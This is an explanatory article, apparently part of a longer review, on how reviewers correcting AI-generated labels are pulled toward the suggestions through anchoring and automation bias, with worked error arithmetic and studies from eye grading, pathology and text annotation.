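# Human review and correction of AI outputs: anchoring bias and annotator expertise

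## How correcting an output differs from labelling the raw input

Machine-learning systems are trained and tested on labelled examples. A label is the answer that someone has recorded for a case, such as a diagnosis for a scan, a category for a photograph, or an outline around a tumour. Annotators, called graders in medicine, can label the raw material directly by recording what they see. In many projects, a system now produces a label first, called a pre-annotation, and a reviewer accepts or changes it. Review is often faster than labelling from scratch, and with a good system it can also give better labels. But people who have seen a suggested answer tend to give answers closer to it, so some of the system's mistakes are recorded as correct answers.

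### One photograph, two tasks

Clinics screen for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, by photographing the back of the eye. A grader then rates the disease in each photograph as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes how fiddly this is. Graders look for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), small bleeds and new vessels. If a photograph shows only one red dot, calling it a microaneurysm makes the case mild, and calling it a bleed makes the case moderate. A speck of dust on the camera lens can look like a microaneurysm.

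A grader who labels from scratch opens the photograph, examines it and picks one of the five grades, with nothing on the screen to suggest one. In the review workflow, the same photograph appears with the text "moderate, according to the AI. Is this correct?", and the grader either confirms that grade or enters another.

A grader labelling a photograph from scratch needs evidence before reaching any answer. A grader reviewing a proposed label of "moderate" for the same photograph already has an answer and may be tempted to look only for something that would justify it, and an ambiguous red dot is enough. Agreeing also takes less effort, since it needs only one click, while disagreeing means finding a fault and supplying a replacement. In some set-ups, agreeing takes no action. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) had trained students review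 grammatical analyses of sentences by writing in an alternative wherever they disagreed. To stop reviewers from approving a line by overlooking it, the researchers added a mark to every line, and reviewers had to delete the mark to approve the whole line.

A suggestion can also prevent an error. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) shows a photograph with proliferative disease that two of three doctors missed when they worked alone. All three doctors who saw the model's scores caught it. In another example, two of three doctors working alone graded a photograph with moderate disease as healthy. The model's highest score was also for "no retinopathy", but the display included a smaller score for "moderate", and all three doctors who saw it gave the right grade. If the display had shown only the top answer, they would have seen only the wrong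 grade. These examples show that suggestions can prevent errors, but not how often, because the model's developers hand-picked them.

### Where the labels go, and why developers use review

Labels have three main uses. Training labels are used to set a model's internal parameters. Test labels serve as the reference standard, the answers developers treat as correct when they score a model. Updating labels come from a system already in use, and developers feed them back into it. Krause and colleagues trained their retinopathy model on more than 1.6 million photographs, tuned its settings on 3,737 and tested it on 1,958. A random error in one of 1.6 million training labels has little effect, but each wrong label in a test set of 1,958 directly affects the score.

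Reviewed labels are used in all of these roles. For *MAPLES-DR* (2024), a public set of detailed retina maps, specialists corrected maps drawn by AI models, and once they had corrected 100 maps of the blood vessels, the team retrained the vessel model on them. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a shorter cycle, in which people correct a model's output on five images at a time and the model is retrained between rounds. For testing, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) covers an effort to relabel ImageNet, a photograph collection long used to compare image classifiers. In its verification phase, annotators revisit the images and can consult predictions from AI models. An earlier case study had encouraged this approach by finding that, on difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from the annotators', they accepted the model's answer or worked it into their own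 about half the time.

People correct outputs instead of labelling from scratch mainly to save time, and with it money. The savings are largest where a label takes long to make. *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) studied images in which annotators must assign every region to a category. Starting from pre-annotations cut the median time per image by 73% to 84%, and cut the estimated time for the whole dataset from six days and 18 hours of non-stop work to one day and 13 hours. For one type of image, the suggested regions were poor, with an average overlap score of 32% against the correct ones, but correcting them was still quicker than starting from scratch. For ultrasound scans of ovaries, *An artificial intelligence platform for automated measurement and count estimation* reports a speed-up of 2.2 times, including the computer's processing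 time. For grammatical analysis, *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) found that working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting.

The evidence that AI assistance saves time is weaker for eye photographs. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* timed two ophthalmologists marking retinopathy damage on 36 images, with one of them using AI assistance on each image, and found no significant difference. With so few images, the study could have missed a modest saving. But in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten eye doctors read 1,796 photographs, and the model's assistance increased grading time, though readers sped up as the experiment went on. This is plausible when the label is a single grade, because most of the time goes into examining the photograph, which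 a conscientious reviewer still has to do.

Time saved is a flawed measure because a dishonest or tired reviewer can save the most time by accepting every suggestion without looking at it. The share of suggestions accepted unchanged has the same flaw, because it rises both when the model improves and when reviewers stop checking.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Psychologists use the term anchoring for the pull that a value seen first, such as a suggested answer, has on a later judgement. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described how people estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, typically by too little. In the paper's best-known demonstration, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated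 the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations. An AI suggestion usually does carry information about the photograph, so some movement towards it is sensible, and the difficulty is to say how much is too much. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, discuss a standard measure, the weight of advice:

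weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist judges that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 would mean that he or she adopted it fully. A positive weight does not by itself show a mistake, because a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate. It is a mistake when the advice is wrong and the person had good reason to know better. The effect is harder to measure with categories, because there is no halfway point between "mild" and "moderate". Instead, it appears when borderline photographs are moved into the category the AI suggested.

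Automation bias is the habit of following an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when a model gives no warning for a diseased eye and the grader moves on. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong output, as when a model grades a dust speck as disease and the grader agrees. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "remain aware" of this tendency.

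Anchoring can occur without a machine, since a colleague's guess or the number on a spun wheel can anchor a grader. Automation bias involves an automated system, but the system doesn't have to suggest a value. A reviewer can make an omission error when the screen shows nothing, because they take the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong. Anchoring can also affect a reviewer who searches the whole photograph carefully but weighs the evidence with "moderate" in mind, whereas automation bias implies that the reviewer cut the search short.

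Anchoring and automation bias overlap in practice, and Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on machine output as a facet of automation bias, but they measure the two separately. For anchoring, they estimate how much weight the AI's number has in the final estimate. For automation bias, they count the cases in which an expert makes a correct independent assessment, then changes it to a wrong one after faulty AI advice. This came to about 7% in their experiment with 28 pathology experts. The count requires an independent assessment for comparison, which ordinary review doesn't produce. When a reviewer wrongly accepts a label of "moderate", the records don't show whether the reviewer was anchored, was inattentive, or would have made the same mistake alone.

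### Counting reviewers' mistakes

What a project can count, given a trustworthy set of correct answers, is outcomes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, sort them into a two-by-two table, which they drew up for an experiment on checking emissions figures from company reports:

| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Correct label | Undercorrection: the system's error stands |
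| Reviewer rejects it | Overcorrection: the reviewer adds an error | Error caught |

The undercorrection rate, u, is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept. The overcorrection rate, o, is the share of right suggestions that they change to something wrong. The rates have different denominators, and a decent system makes far more right suggestions than wrong ones, so even a small o can produce a fair number of bad labels.

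Medical studies mostly use another pair of rates, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or model correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it correctly clears. Krause and colleagues compared three retina specialists' individual grades with the grades they later agreed on as a panel. Each specialist's specificity for moderate-or-worse disease was 99%, but sensitivity ranged from 74.4% to 82.1%, meaning that each missed roughly a fifth or a quarter of the cases.

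Often no trustworthy answer exists, so researchers measure agreement between graders instead. Raw agreement overstates reliability because some of it happens by chance. Two graders who each call 90% of photographs healthy will agree on 82% of them by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If those graders agree on 91%, kappa is (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For ordered grades, a weighted version penalises a disagreement between "none" and "severe" more than one between "none" and "mild". Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles any number of graders, missing data and different kinds of scale.

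Agreement between annotators doesn't measure correctness, and this is a bigger problem when they review a system's suggestions than when they label raw input. Two reviewers who accept every suggestion agree perfectly, even where the system is wrong. Beck and colleagues warn that studies that judge pre-annotation by agreement may overestimate label quality for this reason.

### The arithmetic of reviewed labels

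Take the simplest kind of label, a yes or no: does this photograph show moderate-or-worse retinopathy? Let e be the system's error rate. A wrong label can arise in two ways. The system errs and the reviewer lets it pass, which happens in a share e·u of cases. Or the system is right and the reviewer spoils it, which happens in a share (1 − e)·o. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one automatically gives the right one, so nothing else can go wrong:

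error rate of reviewed labels = e·u + (1 − e)·o

As a hypothetical example, suppose the system labels 1,000 photographs with e = 10%, and reviewers have u = 40% and o = 2%. The system gets 100 photographs wrong. Reviewers catch 60 of those errors and accept 40. They also change 2% of the 900 correct suggestions, or 18. The finished set has 58 wrong labels, an error rate of 5.8%.

Suppose also that the same people get 8% wrong when labelling from scratch. That is 80 wrong labels, compared with 58 after review. But 40 of those 58 are the system's own errors. If the graders' mistakes from scratch are unrelated to the system's, only about 8 of their 80 would fall on photographs that the system also got wrong. Review therefore leaves fewer errors overall, but five times as many on the photographs the system got wrong.

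Whether review wins at all depends on the system. Setting the formula equal to the error rate from scratch, s, gives the break-even point:

e = (s − o) / (u − o) = (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02) ≈ 15.8%

Past that point, reviewers produce worse labels than they would have unaided. In the table, u and o are fixed and the system varies. Review improves on unaided labelling only if it leaves fewer than 80 wrong labels.

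| System's error rate | Wrong labels per 1,000 after review | Of these, the system's own errors | System's true accuracy | Accuracy measured against reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 20 | 95% | 95.1% |
| 10% | 58 | 40 | 90% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 96 | 80 | 80% | 86.4% |
| 30% | 134 | 120 | 70% | 80.6% |

The formula's weakest assumption is that its rates are fixed. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that a more accurate system can strengthen users' trust, making them more likely to follow it uncritically. If the system's error rate fell from 10% to 5% while u doubled to 80%, the reviewed set would contain 59 wrong labels, one more than before the improvement. The formula also treats missed disease and false alarms alike, though reviewers may catch one more readily than the other. And on the full five-step scale, a reviewer can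 replace a wrong grade with another wrong grade. If that happened in a quarter of the 60 rejections in the example, it would add 15 wrong labels to the 58.

The last column of the table concerns testing. A developer who scores the system against reviewed labels counts an answer as right whenever the reviewer accepted it. In the 10% case, reviewers accepted 882 right suggestions and 40 wrong ones, so the system appears 92.2% accurate when it is 90% accurate. The 2.2-point difference arises because the 40 missed errors raise the score by more than the 18 overcorrections lower it. Berzak and colleagues measured this kind of inflation in real test sets. Labels made from scratch need not inflate the score, even when they contain more errors. If 8% of them were wrong at random, the same system would score 83.6%, below its true accuracy, because it would lose credit wherever it was right and the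 grader was wrong. In practice, graders and systems tend to make mistakes on the same blurred photographs, and the more mistakes they share, the higher the score.

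## Why reviewers accept a suggested answer

The undercorrection rate measures how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions, but not why. A reviewer might move too little from the suggested value, look mainly for evidence that supports it, avoid the work of replacing it, trust the system behind it, or decide that the value is good enough. One reviewer could do all five on the same photograph. Researchers also dispute whether accepting a wrong suggestion is a mistake in reasoning, since following advice that is usually right is often sensible.

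### Stopping short

Tversky and Kahneman found that people also adjust too little from a starting value they work out themselves. In one experiment, two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students had time for only the first few multiplications, which give a larger number in the descending sequence. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320.

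One explanation is that adjusting a suggested answer takes effort, so people stop at the first value that seems plausible. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on this account. Suppose a pathologist considers any share of tumour cells from 30% to 50% plausible for a given sample. The pathologist will move down to 50% if the suggestion is 60%, and up to 30% if it is 20%. Either answer seems reasonable, so nothing prompts the pathologist to reconsider.

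If people adjust too little because adjusting takes effort, they should adjust less when they are penalised for time and more when they are penalised for errors. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this by asking people to predict when a bus would leave. Participants could earn up to 100 points per prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. The researchers used the predictions to estimate how far people had moved from their starting value towards the right answer. This distance fell from 50.7% to 31.0% when people lost points for time, and rose from 31.6% to 50.1% when they lost points for errors. The percentages are hard to interpret on their own because nobody could know exactly when the bus would leave, so even an ideal forecaster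 would seem to stop short of the right answer. But that applies to every condition, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

### Looking for support

A reviewer can also take plenty of time and spend it badly. Under selective accessibility, people use the evidence that fits a proposed answer and neglect the rest. Rastogi and colleagues include this in a formula for how someone chooses between two answers, such as "moderate" and "mild":

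final odds = (evidence odds)^α × (suggestion odds)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each term is a ratio. The evidence odds are how many times more likely the visible signs are if the disease is moderate than if it is mild. The suggestion odds are the same ratio for the AI's output, and the prior odds represent what the reviewer believed beforehand. For a perfectly rational reviewer, all three exponents equal 1. In this model, anchoring bias means that β is greater than 1, so the reviewer gives the suggestion more weight than its reliability warrants.

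Selective search distorts the evidence odds instead. Suppose one feature of a photograph favours "moderate" by 2 to 1, and two others each favour "mild" by 2 to 1. If the features are independent, together they favour "mild" by 2 to 1. A grader who sees the suggestion "moderate", finds the one feature that supports it and stops looking will believe that the photograph favours "moderate" by 2 to 1. The grader then adds the AI's opinion to that evidence, which counts the suggestion twice because it also determined where the grader looked. More time may not help, because the grader may use it to find more support. Rastogi and colleagues did not test selective search, so its share in reviewers' errors is unknown.

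### The cost of disagreeing

Some survey respondents learn to choose answers that avoid follow-up questions. Beck and colleagues similarly expected annotators to accept suggestions because rejecting them takes extra work. They borrowed their reasoning from research on dependent verification, in which a clerk checks the code that someone else has assigned to a survey response.

This differs from stopping short because the reviewer may already know or suspect that the suggestion is wrong. A grader who thinks a photograph is probably "mild" can still accept "moderate" if changing it means writing a justification. In that case, anchoring affects the recorded grade but not the grader's opinion. An easier correction form would help this grader, but not one who believes the wrong grade.

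### Trust in the source

How far a reviewer should move towards a suggestion depends on how reliable it is. When the label is a number, a common model treats the final answer as a weighted average:

final answer = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × suggestion

This is the weight-of-advice formula rearranged, with w as the weight. Suppose a sonographer measures a cyst at 20 mm and the software suggests 25 mm. With w = 0.2 the recorded size is 21 mm, and with w = 0.8 it is 24 mm.

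Neither weight is right in itself. If both measurements are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

w = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (suggestion's error)²]

where "error" is the typical size of a mistake, or its standard deviation. If the sonographer is typically off by 4 mm and the software by 2 mm, the best weight is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8. The combined measurement is then typically off by 1.8 mm, which is better than either alone. But suppose the clinic buys a new scanner on which the software is typically off by 8 mm. The best weight drops to 16/(16 + 64), or 0.2. A sonographer who keeps using 0.8 will typically be off by about 6.4 mm, which is worse than working without the software. Heavy trust was correct before the new scanner and harmful after it, though the sonographer's behaviour never changed.

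Calculating w requires the reviewer's own first estimate, which Rosbach and colleagues had from their pathologists. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) instead made the correct answer obvious. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong, since some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a human colleague or an AI, and each teacher then gave their own mark.

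When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair mark was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. If teachers would have given the fair mark of 8 on their own, these averages correspond to a weight of roughly 0.46 on the colleague's harsh mark and 0.53 on the AI's. These averages can mislead, because they would be much the same if half the teachers had kept the proposed 5 and half had entered an 8.

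It is less clear that trust was the reason. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the AI's perceived ability, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh. The teachers gave those ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, an experiment with a biased AI, participants who accepted more of the biased advice also found the AI more helpful (a correlation of 0.43) and were more likely to trust AI in health care (0.35). Here too, trust may have led them to accept the advice, or they may have accepted it and then decided it was useful.

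### Good enough

Annotators who label from scratch have to find the answer themselves, while reviewers are usually asked whether a suggested answer is correct. A busy reviewer may instead judge only whether it is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called the habit of taking the first acceptable option satisficing. It can save a lot of time with little loss of quality when the acceptable options are about equally good, but the loss is greater when the reviewer could have done much better.

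Suppose that label quality runs from 0 to 10, and that a reviewer who would produce a 9 working alone accepts any suggested label of quality 6 or higher. If the system suggests a 3, the reviewer rejects it and writes a 9. If the system suggests a 7, the reviewer accepts it, so the worse suggestion leads to the better final label. The reviewer corrects plain errors but accepts labels between 6 and 9 that they could have improved.

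The tendency to accept a nearly correct answer matters most for labels that can be partly right, such as outlines and written text. If a system draws a tumour's outline around the wrong organ, almost any reviewer will redraw it. If the outline is in the right place but cuts off a thin strip along one edge, the reviewer may well leave it, even though they would have included the strip if drawing from scratch. A new version of the system that raises many suggestions from a 3 to a 7 in quality will look much better to its developers and save reviewers a good deal of work. But the finished labels for those cases will get worse, because reviewers will accept the suggestions instead of redoing them.

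How large a flaw reviewers accept depends partly on how much effort it takes to correct. A reviewer who has to redraw an outline by hand will tolerate a larger flaw than one who can drag a single point. A reviewer who trusts the system may also not look closely enough to see whether a label is a 7 or a 5.

### What happened when 2,784 people checked an AI's figures

Beck and colleagues tested several of these explanations on 2,784 online workers, who each checked ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. The screen showed a figure, attributed to an AI, for one year and one "scope" (direct emissions, purchased electricity or other indirect emissions), and the worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote these figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

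The researchers randomly assigned workers to eight groups, which differed in three conditions. Some workers had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. Some began with three right suggestions and some with three wrong ones. Some could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers predicted that having to type the figure would discourage corrections, that the first three suggestions would affect how workers treated later ones, and that the bonus would improve accuracy. They also predicted that attitudes to AI would matter, and had measured these a week earlier in a survey that 1,230 of the workers completed. All the scores come from the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

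As predicted, workers who had to type a replacement made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but wrongly changed fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. After adjusting for workers' characteristics and time spent, the researchers still found fewer corrections and less overcorrection, but no difference in accuracy.

In the paper's more strongly worded abstract, Beck and colleagues write that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made workers more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, but they don't mention that accuracy was maintained. In the abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) dropped the phrase about engagement but still didn't mention accuracy. A reader of either abstract could easily and wrongly conclude that the typing requirement made the labels worse.

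A likely reason is that having to type a correction discourages bad corrections as well as good ones. A worker who vaguely suspects an error can click "incorrect" without further work, but has to find a better figure before typing one. The net effect on accuracy depends on how often the system errs. With four wrong suggestions in every seven, a one-point fall in the overcorrection rate offsets a rise of only 0.75 points in the undercorrection rate. With one wrong suggestion in ten, it offsets a rise of nine points. If both rates changed by the same amounts with a more accurate system, the typing requirement would improve the labels overall but leave more of the system's own errors in them.

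Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also changed more right suggestions. Scepticism improves accuracy when most suggestions are wrong, but the same habits could easily lower it with a system that is right nine times in ten. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from enthusiasts in other ways that the adjustment missed. It is still worrying that the workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts, because they best represent an ordinary online workforce.

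Neither early errors nor the bonus had a clear effect. Penalties for error did change behaviour in the bus experiment, but Lieder and colleagues took points away for each mistake and showed the loss immediately, whereas Beck and colleagues offered a small prize that nine in ten workers could not win. The workers may also have been doing their best already. Tversky and Kahneman's payments for accuracy hadn't reduced anchoring either.

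The kind of error made a much larger difference than any of the experimental conditions:

| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

The result in the last row may be partly due to workers accepting answers that look adequate, since such a figure does appear in the table and seems fine at a glance. But the workers may also not have understood the rules. On one further table, the suggestion was right, but workers had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise this. Only 21% handled it correctly. If they had been deferring to the AI, nearly all of them would have got it right.

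The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show how many of the errors came from the suggestions and how many the workers would have made anyway. The workers were not specialists, so the 31% figure is weak evidence of how often an accountant would miss such an error.

### When following advice is reasonable

Suppose a reviewer has good reason to believe that a system is right 85% of the time. If the two judge independently, the reviewer should overrule the system only when more than 85% sure of a different answer. A reviewer who follows this rule will accept many wrong suggestions and still be reasoning correctly. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes this objection to much of the research on anchoring to AI, and argues that using information isn't a bias just because it turns out to be wrong.

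Anchoring itself can be defended in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman described such mental shortcuts as "highly economical and usually effective". *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, by Lieder and colleagues, goes further and develops a mathematical case that anchoring can be rational. If thinking takes time and time has value, a person should stop adjusting an answer when the next improvement is worth less than the effort it requires. The answer will still be biased towards the starting value, but reducing that bias further would not be worth the time.

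To show that reviewers rely too much on suggestions, an experiment needs a group that works without them, so that researchers can measure what the suggestions changed. It also has to establish what reviewers had reason to believe about the system's accuracy. And it needs a benchmark, which is the result someone would achieve by making the best use of both the case and the suggestion. Alternatively, researchers can make the suggestion worthless or redundant, so that reviewers should give it no weight.

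*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises the benchmark and separates two ways of falling short of it. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, and each accept 90. One rejects exactly the 10 wrong ones and replaces them with right answers. The other rejects 10 at random, typically one wrong and nine right, and ends up with about 18 wrong labels. The second reviewer relies on the system as often as the first but can't tell good advice from bad, so telling them to trust it less wouldn't address the problem.

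Rastogi and colleagues set out to demonstrate anchoring to AI advice, but their experiments meet only part of this standard. They had online workers predict whether students would pass a class, using facts such as past failures and weekly study time. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which it matched that figure, but it was far less accurate on the test cases.

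In the first experiment, 47 workers judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on the screen, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. For eight students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, which reduced the AI's accuracy to 58.3%. Workers rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. This fits the idea that people stop adjusting too early, though the confidence interval for the trend only just excludes zero. But a perfectly rational worker would also do better with more time to gather evidence against the AI. Because every worker saw the AI's predictions, the experiment can't show how often the same people would have been right without them.

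The second experiment, with 479 workers, included an unaided group. The researchers trained the AI without three useful facts that the workers could see. Unaided workers judged 61.9% of the students correctly and the AI about 60%, while the four groups with AI assistance scored between 61.0% and 61.9%. But on cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, unaided workers were right 61.8% of the time. Assisted workers who had the same 25 seconds were right only 37.5% of the time, or 43.8% if the screen also showed that the AI's confidence was low. This is good evidence that the suggestions changed people's answers.

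This result isn't evidence that people gave the suggestions too much weight. Collins points out that assisted workers did much better than unaided ones where the AI was right, which roughly offset their losses where it was wrong. The workers also had good reason to think the AI was better than it was, because the researchers had told them so.

The experiments by Rastogi and colleagues measured how often workers agreed with the AI, but the formula they propose shows that this measure can't distinguish anchoring from a false belief about the AI's accuracy. Suppose the facts about a student favour "fail" by 3 to 1, and an AI that is 60% accurate predicts "pass". A rational worker who believes the AI is 85% accurate accepts the prediction, because it then favours "pass" by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. A rational worker who knows the true accuracy rejects it, because it favours "pass" by only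 1.5 to 1. An anchored worker with β = 3 also knows the true accuracy but accepts the prediction, because the formula raises 1.5 to the power of β, which gives about 3.4 to 1.

Other experiments come closer to isolating a bias. The number on a wheel of fortune contains no useful information, so any influence it has on people's answers is a bias. In the marking experiment, teachers had a list of correct answers and didn't need the proposed mark, yet labelling it as AI-generated made them more likely to stay near a harsh proposed mark. Neither task is much like grading an ambiguous photograph, where the reviewer needs help and the suggestion is usually informative.

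Collins also argues that people more often give good advice too little weight than too much, and cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This is a fair reason not to teach reviewers to distrust every suggestion. But people working with AI can do worse because they give its advice too little weight or too much, and the average doesn't show which applies to a particular group of reviewers.

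Even perfectly rational reviewers are a problem for someone collecting labels. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a photograph shows mild disease, but a system that is right 85% of the time calls it moderate. If these are the only two possible grades and the judgements are independent, the system has about a 59% chance of being right, so the reviewer should accept its answer. About 41% of the labels accepted in this situation will be wrong, each repeating the system's error, and the record will not include the reviewer's doubt.

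## What suggestions do to text and video annotations

Text is well suited to measuring how suggestions affect labels, because several people can label the same sentence under different conditions and researchers can compare the results word by word. These comparisons go back to the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English that researchers began building in 1989. A program first tagged every word with its part of speech, such as noun or past participle, and annotators then corrected the tags.

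### The experiment that made correction standard

*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, 1993) describes the experiment behind this choice. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts by hand and then corrected the program's tags on four others. Correcting took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, while tagging by hand took 44. Measured against a carefully checked benchmark, the corrected tags were wrong on 4.0% of words and the handmade ones on 5.4%. (A later passage gives 5.4% for the corrected tags too, apparently by mistake.) Pairs of annotators disagreed on 4.1% of words when correcting and on 7.2% when tagging by hand.

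The set-up favoured correcting over tagging by hand. The annotators had trained for 15 hours in correcting and only six in hand tagging, and they did all their hand tagging first, so they were more practised by the time they corrected. The benchmark and the program also both came from the tags of an older collection, the Brown Corpus, so an annotator who left a tag alone may have been more likely to match the benchmark. These advantages probably don't explain the twofold difference in speed, but they could explain the 1.4-point difference in errors. Later projects in German, French and Arabic nevertheless adopted the same workflow.

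### Two parsers and three sets of labels

More than twenty years later, Berzak and colleagues tested how this workflow affects the finished labels. They studied parsers, programs that analyze a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relation. For example, in "you need help", "help" depends on "need" and is its direct object.

Their annotators were five students with two months of training and five months of annotation experience. They worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch, a second reviewed that work, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. Reviewers did not know whether they were checking a person's work or a program's. The researchers scored both parsers against all three sets of labels, counting a word as right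 if the parser had both its link and its relation right.

| Labels used for scoring | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made from scratch, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The Turbo and RBG parsers score almost the same on the labels made from scratch, but on the corrected labels, the parser that supplied the suggestions scores three or four points higher. A developer who tested on corrected Turbo output would conclude that Turbo is clearly the better parser, and one who tested on corrected RBG output would conclude the opposite.

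Each parser also scores about 2.5 points higher on its rival's corrected output than on the labels made from scratch. The two parsers learned from the same data and make some of the same mistakes, so a reviewer who accepts an error from Turbo will sometimes accept one that RBG also makes. Building the test set from a rival's output therefore removes only part of the inflation.

Higher scores don't prove that the labels got worse, because reviewers may have kept parser labels that were right where the human annotator was wrong. To check this, the fifth student compared the versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. The judgments favored the label made from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label, so labels made from scratch were better overall. But the corrected parser label was preferred in more than a third of cases, so part of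 the rise in the parsers' scores was deserved.

The loss of quality was fairly small. For links between words, the labels made from scratch differed from the corrected Turbo output on 444 of 6,979 words. If the judges were always right, the labels made from scratch were better on 284 of these and worse on 160, a net advantage of just under 2% of all words. This may overstate the effect of anchoring, since two people had worked on each label made from scratch and only one on each corrected label.

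Most of the damage came from labels that only one parser had proposed. When a reviewer accepted such a label and an annotator working from scratch chose a different one, judges preferred the from-scratch label 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed the accepted label, judges preferred the from-scratch one only 52% to 58% of the time. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the labels that several parsers agree on and annotating the rest from scratch. This seems sensible, though they didn't test it.

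### How scattered mistakes become systematic

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, looked at the kinds of mistakes people make with and without suggestions. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences from the Penn Treebank by hand, and later tagged the same sentences with suggestions. The suggestions for half of the sentences came from a tagger that was 96.4% accurate, and the rest came from one trained on only 50 sentences, which was 81.6% accurate.

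| Annotator and tagger | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger annotator, accurate tagger | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Stronger annotator, weak tagger | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Weaker annotator, accurate tagger | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Weaker annotator, weak tagger | 94.6% | 95.2% |

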